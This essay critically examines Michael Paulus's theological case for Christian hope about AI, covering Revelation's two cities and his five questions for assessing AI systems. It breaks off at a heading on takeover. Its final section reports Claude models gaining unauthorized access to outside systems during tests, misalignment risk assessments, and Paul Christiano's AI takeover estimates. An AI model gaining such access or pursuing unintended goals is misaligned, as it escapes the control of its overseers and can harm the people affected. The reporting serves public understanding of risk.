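# Michael J. Paulus Jr.'s case for Christian hope about artificial intelligence

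## Who Paulus is and why he rejects both fear and hype

Michael J. Paulus Jr. is a librarian and theologian who leads the libraries at Creighton University, a Jesuit school. He writes about artificial intelligence (AI) from the perspective of eschatology, the branch of Christian teaching about the final destiny of people and the world. He argues that Christians already hope for a renewed world, and that this hope is a better guide to AI than either the fear that machines will ruin humanity or the faith that they will perfect it.

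### Career and books

Paulus came to the subject through apocalyptic literature, which he began exploring about twenty years before his 2022 interview with AI and Faith, a group that brings religious voices into debates on AI ethics. When he began, he was working on the Dead Sea Scrolls Project and studying for a master's in divinity at Princeton Theological Seminary, according to the group's profile of him, *A Conversation in Faith with Michael Paulus*. He later earned degrees in library science and in technology and theology. Creighton University's summary of his career, *Michael Paulus, MLIS, DMin*, lists posts in special collections at the seminary and at Whitman College in Washington State. In 2011 he joined Seattle Pacific University, a Christian university that Free Methodists founded in 1891, where he became dean of the library and assistant provost for educational technology.

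Paulus organized a faculty research group on AI and faith at Seattle Pacific University. The university's *A functional faith* introduces the group's seven members, who came from fields including computer science, philosophy, psychology and business ethics. The philosopher, Rebekah Rice, wanted to know whether people could build a machine that it would be wrong to turn off. Paulus was more interested in the future of human beings and work. The group planned from early on to publish a set of essays. Paulus and the theologian Michael Langford edited these as *AI, Faith, and the Future* (2022).

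On April 12, 2022, Paulus gave the university's Weter Lecture, an annual award lecture, under the title *Artificial Intelligence and the Apocalyptic Imagination*. When he announced it, he wrote that it was part of a book he was finishing. Cascade Books published the book in May 2023 under the same main title, with the new subtitle *Artificial Agency and Human Hope*. He had sent it to the publisher before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a 2024 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Hope*, he recalled that when the book came out, almost everyone was having the conversations he had been hoping for. Because the lecture also predates ChatGPT, the machines it discusses are mostly voice assistants, warehouse systems and a robot vacuum cleaner.

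Paulus was still at Seattle Pacific when he wrote that essay. By March 2026, when the librarian Lauren Hays published her *Interview with Author Michael Paulus on Hope in the Library*, he had moved to Creighton University. Bloomsbury had just released *Hope in the Library*, his essays on what libraries can do as AI spreads. The same year, Creighton named him executive director of a new institute on technology and human flourishing.

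### What he means by AI and by apocalypse

In the lecture, Paulus uses "AI" for any automated data processing by computational artifacts. He knows that people dispute the term. It can be defined broadly enough to include a pocket calculator or a thermostat, or so narrowly that it excludes every machine, since none in 2022 matched everything that human intelligence can do. His robot vacuum cleaner falls somewhere in between. It maps his floor and learns to avoid his dog's messes, but it will never identify the dog as the cause. It also turns the details of his house into data that the manufacturer can pass on. The factory that built it runs on a much larger system of data, models and human workers, which raises many more ethical questions.

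The Greek word behind "apocalypse" means an uncovering. Capitalized, "Apocalypse" is another name for Revelation, the last book of the Christian Bible, in which a writer named John describes a series of visions. Most people now take the word to mean the end of the world. In *AI and the Apocalyptic Imagination*, a post of November 20, 2018 for the religion site Patheos, Paulus looked up "apocalyptic" in two reference works. Wikipedia defined it in terms of the end of the world. The *Oxford English Dictionary* began with Revelation and disclosure, and mentioned catastrophe only in an addition drafted in March 2008.

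The older sense belongs to what Paulus calls the literature of the oppressed. People whose emperor reads their mail and persecutes them may write in code about a radically different world. In the lecture, Paulus draws on Anathea Portier-Young, who reads the Jewish apocalypses as resistance to empire. Their writers told a terrorized people that the powers over them would pass and that God's justice would order the future.

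Paulus corrects this picture somewhat for Revelation in a footnote to the lecture. Most scholars agree that John did not write during a systematic or widespread persecution. Some of the churches he addressed were suffering, but he scolded others for their complacency or for going along with evil. So Revelation was written under an empire, partly for people who had grown comfortable in it. That arguably suits Paulus's purpose better, since most of his readers are customers of the technology companies rather than their victims.

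Paulus calls the outlook these texts teach the "apocalyptic imagination." It means seeing the present in light of a promised, better world that has already begun to arrive. For Christians, that arrival began with the resurrection of Jesus, and Revelation pictures it as the city of Babylon giving way to the New Jerusalem.

Paulus applies apocalyptic thought to AI in particular because talk about AI is already full of it. The lecture cites the religion scholar Robert Geraci, who traced many visions of AI directly to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic theology, and repeats a description of AI as "the Second Coming and the Apocalypse at the same time." Paulus thinks people have mostly borrowed the narrow end-of-the-world part of that theology.

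He also thinks the bright and dark versions belong together. For some years he taught a class that paired Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis*, a seventeenth-century vision of a society made powerful by science, with Michel Foucault's account of prisons, factories and schools as systems of surveillance. In a Patheos post of November 13, 2018, he describes Bacon's vision collapsing into Foucault's and quotes the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin's remark that every utopia contains a dystopia, and vice versa. Either view alone is incomplete, because Bacon was right that knowledge of nature has improved human life and Foucault was right about the surveillance.

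### Fear: a film about killer machines

Paulus's main example of fear about AI is *Do You Trust This Computer?*, a 2018 documentary by Chris Paine that combines dozens of interviews with people such as Elon Musk. Paulus goes through it almost scene by scene. The film opens with a line from *Frankenstein* in which the creature claims mastery over his maker. It then shows clips from old films, including one of a Terminator's foot crushing a human skull. It mentions self-driving cars and medical diagnosis but immediately warns of lost jobs, class warfare, autonomous weapons, and computational propaganda. Near the end, Musk says that people must merge with AI or be left behind.

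One of Paulus's complaints is that the discussion slips from things people do with AI, such as spreading disinformation on Facebook, to AI as a quasi-divine power with purposes of its own. These problems have different remedies, and a viewer who confuses them may well miss that a legislature could act on the first this year.

Paulus objects more to the film's effect on its audience. He draws on a review by Lauren deLisa Coleman, who wrote that the film-makers seemed to aim at "paralysis by fear" and that social movements usually need a specific cultural narrative to take hold. Paulus agrees, and says the film leaves viewers with familiar images of terror and "in a narrative vacuum," with no story in which they have a part.

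*‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* (2018), a Los Angeles Times review, also found the film alarming and "breezy to a fault," but still recommended it as a lively introduction to what was probably the most important public issue of the time. Neither the reviewer nor Paulus had evidence of what audiences did after seeing it. By Paulus's own account, the film closes with a statement that AI is a multibillion-dollar industry with almost no regulations, which is at least a hint about what to do. Paulus objects to fear because it motivates people poorly. He does not argue in the post that the risk is small, and a frightening film can be right about the risk even if it fails to move people to act.

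### Hype: Amazon in Las Vegas

For the opposite extreme, Paulus went to re:MARS, Amazon's first public event on machine learning, automation, robotics and space, held in Las Vegas in 2019. He discussed it in a 2021 conference paper, *Hope and Longing in Las Vegas*, and then in the lecture, and he reused the title for a chapter of the 2023 book. He liked the setting because a casino shuts its visitors in a maze without day or night and gives them a new role to play for the benefit of the house.

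Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, had announced the event by saying that the world was at the start of "a golden age of AI." One senior executive told the audience that AI could conquer the most daunting challenges, "like exploring space or curing cancer." The uses Amazon showed were more practical: recommendation systems, delivery forecasts, warehouse robots, drones, and new abilities for its voice assistant Alexa.

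The conference paper calls the pandemic a "global stress test" of these expectations. Amazon canceled the 2020 event, but orders soared and the company set an earnings record that year. It nearly doubled its human workforce to do what its machines could not, and it managed those workers largely by software. In the lecture, Paulus relies on a June 2021 *New York Times* investigation, which found that Amazon's systems for hiring, supervising and dismissing staff "burned through workers," fired some by mistake, delayed benefits and hindered communication. Paulus suggests that people may remember AI as one of the most abused technologies of the pandemic.

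The contrast is effective, but it proves less than it seems to. Nobody at re:MARS promised to cure cancer by the spring of 2020, so problems in Amazon's personnel department that year do not refute the promise. Amazon's need to hire people shows the limits of its robots at the time, but little about later ones. The investigation also found that the systems were "uneven and strained" before the pandemic, so the pandemic exposed an existing fault. Paulus also uses the term AI broadly enough to cover any software that fires a worker or stalls a payment. Someone who reserves the term for systems that learn from data could reply that some of these failures were ordinary bad administration, done by computer.

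Still, the same company that offered the public a better life through automation ran an automated system that treated many of its own workers as replaceable. The executives' forecast could be right in every technical detail and the warehouse could stay as it was, because the forecast covers what machines will be able to do, not how people will use them.

### Hope, optimism and prediction

Optimists and pessimists about AI both make predictions by extending current trends. Paulus wants hope to be something other than a prediction. In *What Could Possibly Go Right?*, an April 2019 Patheos post, he discusses a Pew Research Center survey in which majorities of Americans predicted a weaker economy and a broken political system. He relays Bryan Alexander's criticism that the report blended what people thought was likely with what they wanted. A footnote in the lecture similarly distinguishes probable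 futures, which researchers study with data, surveys and trends, from preferred futures, which call for criticism and judgment.

For Paulus, though, hope goes beyond preference to trust in a future that God has promised and that people can take part in now. He draws on the Catholic theologian John Haught, who describes biblical faith as the experience of "being grasped by 'that which is to come.'" Haught says theology must credit the future with some kind of power to act, a future that "comes to meet us, takes hold of us, and makes us new." Paulus combines this idea with human action when he speaks of a better future we can create, "but also a future that comes to us."

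His writing on jobs shows this approach in practice. *The Advent of Automation*, from December 2019, reports an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that about 40 percent of work activities and 10 percent of occupations would be automated within ten years. Paulus asks how many workers will need retraining, as a forecaster would. But he also works back from a future that the writer Dorothy Sayers imagined in 1942, in which people work for love of the work itself, and asks which parts of today's working life already lead there. He suggests that creative work and care may be things nobody should automate even if somebody can, an answer that does not depend on the estimated percentages.

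Haught's phrase allows a mild reading and a strong one, and Paulus moves between them. On the mild reading, a picture of the future changes what people do today, as an architect's drawing changes what builders do. Anyone can accept this, and the picture need not be true to have that effect. On the strong reading, the future acts on the present because God is bringing it about. This is a claim about reality, and it lets the hope survive a bad decade because the hope rests on God's promise. But an unbelieving reader has no reason to accept it.

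It is unclear whether Paulus keeps hope and optimism apart in his own writing, and others who know his work see optimism in it. The notes to his episode of Richard Randolph's podcast, *Will AI and Spirituality Co-Evolve?*, describe him as "fundamentally optimistic about the future of AI" and, in the same sentence, as charting "a hopeful middle course." The AI and Faith profile calls him "bullish" on the technology's benefits.

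It is hard to call Paulus's view of technology anything but optimism, if a temperate kind. In the same 2019 post that asks for "true and realistic hopes" in place of optimism, he says that advancing technology has made people "better humans" and can continue to improve us, though he denies that we are perfect or ever could be. His *9.5 Theses about Technology* (2019) finds "cause for hope" in our technological future while asking readers to get beyond naïve optimism. In the 2024 essay, Paulus expects some progress on problems such as biased data and surveillance because so many different people and organizations are working on them. He turns to what he calls theological justifications only after giving this reason.

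But Paulus himself said in November 2018 that in the futures people have imagined and then built, "things don't simply get better." He is also uneasy with optimism in others. In the lecture, he questions the cheerful conclusion of Kai-Fu Lee, the AI expert who co-wrote the story collection *AI 2041*, that human qualities "always saved the day," because he could not see in the stories how they had done it.

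The distinction between optimism and hope is sound, but Paulus holds both. His optimism rests on the history of tools and medicine and on the number of people now working on AI ethics, so bad news could weaken it. His hope rests on a promise. A Christian could share that hope and still expect the next twenty years of AI to go badly, and someone with no religion could share his optimism. When Paulus writes that there are "reasons for hoping," he is often giving reasons for optimism.

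## The argument that AI can have a place in God's new creation

A hope that rests on God's promise can guide people's use of AI only if the promise has something to do with machines. The Bible does not mention computers, so Paulus has to get there by inference. Paulus makes the case in his 2022 lecture, mostly from Revelation's two cities. He expands it in the 2023 book, which has a chapter on the Apocalypse and two more on technological and informational apocalypses. He does not number his steps, but the lecture's argument comes to this:

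1. Revelation describes the present as well as the future, so Babylon and New Jerusalem are both at work in every actual city.
2. The resurrection of Jesus has already begun the new creation, God's transformation of the existing world.
3. New Jerusalem transforms human culture and does not discard it. The nations bring their "glory" into the city (Revelation 21:26), and this plausibly includes technology.
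4. AI is a human work of the kind that the nations could bring.

Paulus concludes that God may condemn some AI along with Babylon and give some a lasting place in New Jerusalem. If so, what people do with AI now could matter permanently. He writes that technologies which escape condemnation as agents of counter-creation "may be glorified as agents of new creation." He is careful to say "may," but he leaves out the possibility that a technology is neither condemned nor glorified. Most tools wear out, and a voice assistant from 2022 could be useful, harmless and gone in ten years.

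### Two cities in one place

Babylon in Revelation is Rome. John accuses it of growing rich on exploited workers, keeping the peace by killing and enslaving people, and believing it will last forever. Paulus sees this as a pattern any empire can repeat. New Jerusalem is the alternative, a society with peace and justice in place of violence and exploitation.

Paulus finds evidence in the order of John's story that Babylon and New Jerusalem are both present now. The New Testament scholar David deSilva points out that the plot is not entirely linear, though readers often take it as a simple sequence in which Babylon falls and then New Jerusalem arrives. John mentions New Jerusalem coming down in chapter 3, long before he describes it in chapter 21. An angel announces Babylon's fall in chapter 14, before John shows it. Paulus thinks this supports seeing both Babylon and New Jerusalem in the seven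 real cities whose churches John addresses.

The early announcements are weak evidence for that. Rome was still standing when John had the angel cry that Babylon had fallen. Similarly, the mention of New Jerusalem in chapter 3 shows that John was sure the city would come, but it is little evidence that it had already reached Asia Minor. The letters to the churches support Paulus's argument better, because their mixture of praise and blame shows that John saw two ways of life side by side.

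That is enough if the two cities are patterns of behavior, and a secular historian could accept that about Roman Ephesus or Amazon. But it does not establish which parts of a warehouse belong to which city. Paulus leaves that to his five questions for judging AI systems.

### Has the new creation begun?

The claim about the resurrection requires more faith. Paulus takes it from the English New Testament scholar N. T. Wright, who argues that the first Christians saw the resurrection as both a very strange event within the present world and the founding event of a new one. The new creation therefore overlaps with the present creation and transforms it. The Gospel stories fit this idea, because the risen Jesus still has his wounds, which means God has renewed his old body rather than replaced it.

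Jörg Frey, another New Testament scholar, thinks Wright plays down the break between old and new. He made this criticism in a 2017 chapter on Wright's work on the apostle Paul, which a theology blogger summarizes in *Jörg Frey’s critique of the neutralisation of apocalyptic*. Frey says Wright reads apocalyptic language too symbolically and puts too much weight on what has already begun. Paul expected a day of judgment, probably within his own lifetime, when the present evil age would pass away. Frey also rejects the opposite view, that Christ's coming simply broke with Israel's history. He thinks God keeps faith with that history and may still bring the world to an "end."

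The blogger defends Wright in part, suggesting that the great change Paul expected was the overthrow of pagan Rome, some time before any final renewal of heaven and earth. But the blogger also thinks Paul saw Christ's rule over the nations as still to come, so even this defense shifts the emphasis from the present to the future.

Frey's criticism is more awkward for Paulus than for Wright. Wright was writing about Paul, and Frey concedes that Paul's letters do not contain the "radical dissolution of the present world" that Frey finds in Revelation 19–21. But Paulus builds on Revelation, above all on chapter 21, where John begins by saying that the first heaven and the first earth have passed away.

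Paulus has a reply from four verses later: "Behold, I am making all things new." He cites commentators who take the present tense to suggest that God is already and continually renewing things. He also quotes Brian Blount, who says that the old "will remain a constituent part of the new." The tense is weak evidence, since a speaker within a vision of the future would naturally use the present for what is happening in the vision. John describes both a passing away and a making new, and how much of the old a reader thinks will survive depends on which description they use to interpret the other.

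### What the nations bring

Jacques Ellul, a French critic of technological society, read the same chapters and concluded that nothing people build survives. He wrote two companion books on the subject. *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, describes a civilization that pursues efficiency in every field and now runs largely by itself. Ellul compares a person in it to a slot machine token, which starts the operation and takes no further part. *The Meaning of the City* (1970) goes back to Cain, who murdered his brother and then founded the first city in the Bible. Ellul calls the city a "counter-creation," a rebellion against God that grows stronger than its builders. He argues that nobody can reform it and that God will replace it at the end of time, with "no continuity" between the old city and the new.

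In Patheos' *The Meaning of the City*, Paulus calls Ellul's book "both stimulating and unsatisfying." He likes Ellul's description of the city as an autonomous system of many agents, something like an ancient form of AI. In the lecture, Paulus agrees with much of Ellul's diagnosis but says that he missed Revelation's affirmation of the city. The Bible begins in a garden, but John chose to end it in a city of earthly materials, where God comes to live. Paulus had found support against Ellul in the English writer Charles Williams, whose view he presented in *From the City to the Cloud* (2019). Ellul saw technological work as counter-creation, while Williams saw it as "co-creation," a way of taking part in what God is making.

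This is a good reply to the claim that God rejects cities as such, but it does not show that anything people have made will be part of the new city. God could give people the kind of place they had always tried to build without using anything they had made.

Paulus's argument depends on the verse about the glory of the nations. He notes that ancient cities depended on trades such as metalworking, glassmaking and tent-making, and finds it "easy to imagine some technology" among the gifts. He also cites the lament over Babylon in Revelation 18, which includes the loss of musicians, artisans, millers and weddings. Paulus sees these as good things that are caught up in a collapsing empire and will need a new city.

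John never says that they find one. He says that nobody will hear the millstone in Babylon again and does not mention it afterward. The heavenly creatures also give God "glory" and "honor" in chapter 4, so the nations may be bringing praise rather than goods.

Isaiah 60, which John's scene echoes, gives Paulus some support. In that prophecy, the ships of Tarshish carry silver and gold to Jerusalem. In Isaiah 2, the same kind of ship is among the proud things God will humble, so one technology can serve pride and later God. The computer scientist Derek Schuurman makes a similar case in *AI Won't Get Us to Heaven* (2025), asking why eternity should include harps and the ships of Tarshish but not computers.

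It is hard to know how literally to take any of this. In a passage that AI and Faith quotes, Paulus gives the size of New Jerusalem as some 1,500 miles on each side, and a vision on that scale is a poor basis for listing what the new creation will contain. Revelation does suggest that God values human culture, but it contains much less about the fate of particular objects. The first, more modest claim may be all that Paulus needs. If a hiring system treats applicants fairly, the good it does them could matter forever even if the software is not part of the new creation.

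### Is AI still a craftsman's work?

In his 2024 essay, Paulus adds an argument from Hugh of St. Victor, a twelfth-century theologian. Hugh distinguished the work of God, who creates out of nothing, from the work of nature and the work of the artificer, a human craftsman who makes new things out of existing ones.

Paulus gives Hugh's examples from Genesis in Patheos' *Forms of Creation*. God creates, the earth brings forth, and Adam and Eve sew aprons. The aprons reflect poorly on technology, since the couple make them after eating the forbidden fruit and discovering that they are naked. Hugh thought that human work is flawed and often deforms what God has formed. But he also held that God's work in Christ transforms both natural and human works, so technology can help restore what people have damaged. Paulus extends this to AI, provided it is "connected with the work of a greater agent."

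Hugh gives Paulus a reason to think that made things matter to God, one that does not depend on a single verse of Revelation. But Hugh's categories fit a loom better than a machine that acts for itself, which could belong with the aprons or with the people who sewed them. In the same post, Paulus calls autonomous systems "artificial artificers with creative powers," which makes AI a craftsman as well as a product, but his argument about the gifts of the nations treats it as a product.

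The problem hardly arises for his robot vacuum cleaner, but it is more serious for newer systems. Chris Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke about AI models at the Vatican in May 2026. *The Rival Theologies of Artificial Intelligence* (Umphrey, 2026) quotes him as saying that they are "grown," which sounds like Hugh's work of nature. But Olah also said that they are "made from us, from our words," which is close to Hugh's definition of craft.

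Thomas Aquinas, writing a century after Hugh, may offer a way to combine the two. He seems to deny that an artifact can be a natural whole. A house, for example, is an arrangement of stone, wood and metal, and it tends to fall back into them. The European Conservative's *Artificial Intelligence and Christian Culture* cites Michael Rota, who thinks this reading may oversimplify Aquinas. Rota's example is bread, which Aquinas treats as a substance in his discussion of the Eucharist even though bakers make it. On that view, something people make can have a nature of its own. AI might be like bread in this respect, though the comparison does not show that it is.

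Even then, AI fits badly into Revelation's picture of gifts, in which people bring the glory of the nations into the city. If AI is only a product, God's judgment of it is largely a judgment of the makers and users who answer for what it does. If AI is an agent in a fuller sense, it might have to answer for itself, and Christians would have to ask whether God could redeem it. Paulus writes that New Jerusalem reconciles "even artificial agency" with God, nature and humanity, but he does not explain what reconciliation would mean for a machine.

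### Is human nature fixed?

AI may also change the people who use it. In *Transhumanism and the Image of God*, Jacob Shatzer argues that technology is preparing people for a transhuman future, in which it alters human nature, and ultimately for a posthuman one. He describes technology as "sneaking its values into us at almost every turn." In Patheos' *Human Futures*, Paulus replies that Shatzer, like Ellul, treats technology as a force that overwhelms human choice, leaving resistance as the only option. He contrasts Shatzer with Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, who also fear that technology makes people passive but hold its human makers wholly responsible.

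Paulus also objects that Shatzer's idea of human nature is static. Natural selection is still shaping the species, and human culture now changes it more than natural selection does. He quotes the first letter of John: "what we will be has not yet been revealed." If human nature were fixed, any technology that changed it would be a corruption, and Paulus would have to give up some of his hopes for AI.

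The quotation supports his argument less than it seems to, because John adds in the same verse that believers will be like Christ when he appears. John leaves the details of the change open but is clear about its outcome. Shatzer could accept a transformation that God brings about and still reject one that a company sells. Evolution does not settle the matter either, because it shows that people change but not which changes are good.

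### If the ending is certain

In his interview with AI and Faith, Paulus says that God's kingdom is greater than any empire and that "we can participate in it." This is his answer to someone who might see little reason to repair a biased algorithm because God will bring about New Jerusalem anyway. In the lecture, Paulus points out that John rebukes the complacent and asks for love, faith, service and patient endurance. John's readers also had to work out what was Babylonian about the system they lived in, and perhaps belonged to. DeSilva adds that John encourages only nonviolent resistance, even though his visions are violent.

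This is a reasonable answer. John promises that Babylon will fall but does not say whose work will fall with it. A manager who accepts Paulus's argument has more at stake in the warehouse software than one who expects everything to perish. Paulus offers no evidence, though, that believers actually act as if more were at stake.

Participation also gives little guidance on how much danger to accept. If New Jerusalem will come whatever happens, no disaster with AI is final, and someone could conclude that large risks are tolerable. Paulus could answer that John condemns Rome for the people it killed, even though New Jerusalem still comes. That is a good reason for caution, but it is based on justice for the victims rather than confidence about the future.

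Other Christians worry that people will claim too much of God's work for themselves. The Theopolis Institute's *becoming what we make* objects to a similar argument, that AI is a divine gift for building a city people might not otherwise be able to build. It replies that John saw the holy city coming down from heaven. This objection applies less to Paulus, because in his account God gives people the city and they bring gifts to it. In the 2024 essay, Paulus writes that AI can help people form "new creations," in the plural, but says only that they may hope for it to take part in "new creation."

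### Readers who do not share the faith

Paulus offers readers who do not believe in the resurrection a shared "ethical minimum" for assessing what technologies do. He cites a 2021 report from a G20 interfaith group that asked religious communities to contribute "shared ethical injunctions" to AI policy. He finds similar commitments in writers who do not argue from Revelation. Ruha Benjamin, for example, shows in *Race After Technology* how software can reinforce racism, as when chatbots repeat derogatory language. In the interview with AI and Faith, Paulus hopes that a pluralistic society can agree on where it wants to go and then ask how technology could help.

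He adjusts his language accordingly. In the lecture abstract, he wrote of ways that artificial agency "may participate in new creation." In the abstract for the book's *Introduction* (2023), he wrote that it "may help us create a better world," though other descriptions of the book keep the theological phrase. When Hays asked him in 2026 what readers should take from his library book, he expressed hope for "our societies, our species, our world" and did not mention God.

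A secular reader can agree with nearly all of this. But agreement about the ethical minimum does not support the argument about new creation, because Benjamin could object to racist software without appealing to Revelation.

### Babel and Jerusalem in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Pope Leo XIV also contrasts two building projects in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI. The Vatican's summary identifies them as the construction of the Tower of Babel and the rebuilding of Jerusalem. People can let technology and progress alone guide their civilization, or they can put human dignity at the center and treat technical progress as a tool. Paulus reads Babel similarly, as a criticism of self-serving, imperial power rather than of cities or technology as such.

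Leo's Jerusalem, though, is a city that people rebuild, while Paulus's comes down from heaven. Leo uses the image to discuss what people should build and for whom, which does not depend on whether a machine could last forever. He also distinguishes people from machines more sharply than Paulus does. In a passage that Umphrey quotes, Leo writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence" and lack the spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. That is hard to reconcile with Paulus's "artificial artificers." A Catholic who follows Leo can work for better AI because of the people it affects, without taking a view on whether the nations will bring it into New Jerusalem.

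## Five questions for judging AI systems

Paulus closes his 2022 lecture with five questions to help people who build or buy AI tell whether it belongs to Babylon or to New Jerusalem. He calls them "something like an apocalyptic scorecard." He takes his standard of a good society from the new creation, but much of the detail comes from the history of information. Paulus returns to both in the 2023 book, which opens with a chapter on information revolutions and has a late chapter called "Assessing Real and Imagined AI."

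### Three earlier revolutions

The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the spread of computing an information revolution that is changing how people understand themselves, as Copernicus, Darwin and Freud did. He says intelligent agents no longer have to be human. In the lecture, Paulus identifies three earlier information revolutions, each of which gave people something that AI could expand or undo.

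The earliest was reflective attention. Between about 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* emerged and began to make art and complex weapons, which researchers take as signs of better memory and abstract thought. People could think about information instead of just reacting to it, so they could plan, tell stories, imagine a different world and spread falsehoods. Paulus fears that AI could return people to reacting without thinking, because companies use it to compete for their attention. He draws on James Williams, who describes three levels of distraction. Distracted people may fail to do what they meant to do that afternoon, drift over the years from who they wanted to be or, at worst, lose the ability to work out what is worth wanting.

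Cities came next, some time after farming began about 12,000 years ago. Their courts, markets and temples let many people pursue goals that nobody could reach alone. Paulus calls this power "structural agency". He compares cities to AI because both partly run themselves, and both often become oppressive unless people keep correcting them.

About 5,000 years ago, the institutions of these cities developed writing, and libraries followed by the second millennium BCE. Their keepers preserved texts, chose which ones deserved attention, and helped readers get to them. People could learn from earlier generations and write for later ones. Paulus worries that today's technology can automate deception as easily as it spreads knowledge.

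This history covers a long period briefly, and specialists could dispute its dates. The scorecard does not depend on those dates, since anyone who values attention, institutions and libraries can ask how AI affects them. The history also gives a reason not to treat every task a machine takes over as a loss, since writing took over some of the work of memory and Paulus counts it as a gain.

### What he asks, and what would answer it

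Paulus names three of his questions after what these revolutions produced. The other two, on justice and on reforming failed systems, have more to do with Revelation's criticism of Babylon. He does not say what evidence would answer any of them, so the last column of this table is a suggestion.

| Heading | What Paulus asks | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective attention | What are the ultimate goals? Did enough different people help to set them, and can people keep examining and revising them? | Records of who chose the goals and who objected; studies of whether users get done what they set out to do |
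| Structural agency | What do people achieve together through the system? Does someone keep adjusting it so that it adds to their power to act? | A list of the decisions people have handed over, and how often they overrule the system successfully |
| Knowledge augmentation | Are people learning more and seeking wisdom, and does the system help? | Tests of what users understand when they work without it |
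| Ethical foundation | Does the system advance justice and peace in politics, the economy and society? | Error rates for different groups; wages and working conditions; military uses |
| Reformation | What habits prepare people to work with the system, against it and beyond it? If it fails, how can they reject, reform or resist it? | A shutdown procedure that someone has tried; a usable alternative; a record of past repairs |

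The questions work well on a system like Amazon's personnel software. An assessor would ask, under structural agency, whether a manager could stop a mistaken dismissal and, under reformation, how a worker could get the job back. Amazon could look up the answers to both questions.

The answers are hard to combine into an overall judgment because Paulus gives no scores or weights, and no minimum that a system must reach under each heading. If a tutoring program taught children very well but sold their data, two careful people could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether a school should buy it. That may be acceptable in a guide to discussion, but the name "scorecard" overstates what the questions can do.

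### A trial run on *AI 2041*

Paulus applies the questions to *AI 2041* (2021), in which the novelist Chen Qiufan tells ten stories set two decades ahead and Kai-Fu Lee discusses the technology. Lee concludes that AI "will open the door to a radiant future for humanity." Paulus mentions eight of the stories and examines them in terms of attention, agency and knowledge.

In "The Golden Elephant," an insurance app uses biased data to rate someone as too risky and distracts a character from pursuing a relationship with that person. In "Gods Behind the Masks," deepfakes trap another character in a world of deception. Some characters stop to reflect, but they do it alone, and Paulus finds no communities in which people learn to reflect together.

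He also finds people handing more and more decisions to machines. Characters in "The Job Savior" struggle to find meaning and dignity as machines take their work. "The Holy Driver" shows what Paulus calls a "worker of the gaps," who is needed only until AI can do the rest. In "Isle of Happiness" and "Dreaming of Plenitude," AI helps people fulfill themselves, but even there he sees no shared place where they could examine what the systems are doing or plan ahead, a situation he compares to Babel.

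There are also no libraries. Printed books become important only after digital society collapses, and schools mostly teach skills for the remaining jobs. Paulus likes an image from "Twin Sparrows" that compares estranged twins to two frogs, each seeing a small piece of sky from its own well. The twins see more once they combine their views and their personal AIs. Paulus wants to know what would connect the views of more than two people.

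A short story about twins has little room for a library, so leaving one out is weak evidence of what Chen or Lee thinks about libraries. Paulus's criticism of Lee's conclusion is stronger. Lee credits human qualities with bringing about a good outcome, but he also admits that a world of plenty would need an "improbable shift for corporations," unlikely cooperation between nations and an end to greed and vanity. Brave or clever individuals cannot achieve all that without institutions, and Paulus is right that Lee has not said which ones they would need.

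Another critic, Hernandez, in *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, thought that the book promoted AI more than it examined it. But according to Parsons (2021), in *Twenty Years From Now*, Lee chose his tone because he believes that too much negativity could bring about the bad outcomes people fear. Paulus makes a similar complaint about frightening films, so he has little reason to object to Lee's motive.

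Paulus's trial of his questions is least informative about disaster. In "Quantum Genocide," a mad scientist uses autonomous weapons to destroy human civilization. Paulus gives this story one sentence, as a reminder that the problem of war remains, and does not explain how his questions could have helped anyone prevent the destruction.

### From a robot vacuum cleaner to 2026

Paulus opens the lecture with the possibility of losing control of machines. His first example is *R.U.R.*, the 1921 play by Karel Čapek that introduced the word "robot," in which artificial workers rebel and destroy humanity. He then turns to the AI scientist Melanie Mitchell, who wrote in her 2019 book, *Artificial Intelligence*, that AI had advanced in some narrow areas but was "nowhere close" to general human intelligence. She was startled by colleagues who expected human-like AI within thirty years, and surprised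 that famous people were already warning about superhuman AI.

Paulus then jokes that his robot vacuum cleaner cannot decide to eliminate the dog that makes so much work for it, and that if it did, he would bet on the dog.

The joke describes the real problem quite well. A machine pursues a goal, and a living creature is in the way. Paulus is relaxed about it because the machine is weak, or in his words, because of "its current technology stack." That was fair for a vacuum cleaner in 2022, but it would not be a reason to relax about a more powerful machine.

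Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during tests. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) gives the company's own estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. According to a blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of this risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low."

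METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the misalignment section that October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk as of July was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Paulus likewise trusts his vacuum cleaner because its abilities are limited. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but redacted nothing.

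The researcher Paul Christiano was much more alarmed. He helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback and had just joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. On November 9, 2026, he opened a lecture series in Toronto by warning of a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would "call the shots" and that neither an ordinary person nor the president could stop them, any more than one citizen could stop the US military. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A week later, Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

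These are one person's rough estimates, but he is not a habitual pessimist. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people could make it safe. Constantin lists, among the things that changed his mind, hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. Mitchell's 2019 description no longer fits such systems, and the lecture's calm about loss of control depended partly on it.

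### Would the questions catch a takeover?

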